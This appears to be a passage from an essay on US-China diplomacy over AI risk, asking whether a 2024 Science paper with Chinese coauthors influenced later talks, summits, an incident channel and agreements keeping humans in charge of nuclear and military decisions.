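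Beijing's statements also became more specific. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety, although the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, not loss of control. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced this. They are rightly cautious, because Chinese leaders had many other advisers and were themselves watching AI improve.

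### The official talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, a few days before *Science* published the paper, so the published version can't have prompted the meeting. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the Venice signatories praised the meeting. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls their statement brief and non-binding, but more than the two governments had managed on other shared problems.

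Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by April his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The gap makes it hard to link anything that happened in 2026 to the 2024 paper.

The two governments agreed to a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. By then officials had more immediate reasons to talk. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) focuses on cybersecurity and on each country's interest in preventing the other from releasing a rogue system. That summer's Hugging Face incident drew attention in both countries, according to Thorbecke. The attack probably did more to focus attention than a two-year-old Science article.

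Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the American side of the talks, was still using the argument that the Chinese coauthors were supposed to weaken. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank). He was answering a call for an immediate slowdown, whereas "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) asked governments to be ready to halt particular systems, so he wasn't directly rejecting the paper's proposal. But if Yao's and Xue's names had persuaded Washington that China might show restraint, Bessent would probably have heard about it.

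Later that month, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Thorbecke had warned against mixing the two subjects because one side might trade safety promises for lower tariffs or access to chips. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

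The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither government credits scientists or their publications in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The *Science* paper had called for international agreements in general terms and for companies to report incidents to regulators, but it didn't propose a hotline between governments.

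Supporters of the talks disagree about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to produce agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects this approach for treating the talks like an arms control negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests starting with how to test models for extreme risks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that other former officials emphasise what Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities.

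The 2024 paper is most relevant to Carnegie's approach because its authors had already agreed that existing tests were inadequate, since they can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. McGuire's goal requires governments that are willing to bind themselves, which coauthorship among professors can't provide.

Bessent said by 11 November that the new dialogue had launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence but did not define it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering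 Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and the paper's authors would surely welcome it, since they had warned about militaries handing decisions to machines. Like their author list, though, the agreement is a weak signal because it requires very little of those who send it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither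 government has explained how the arrangement would work.
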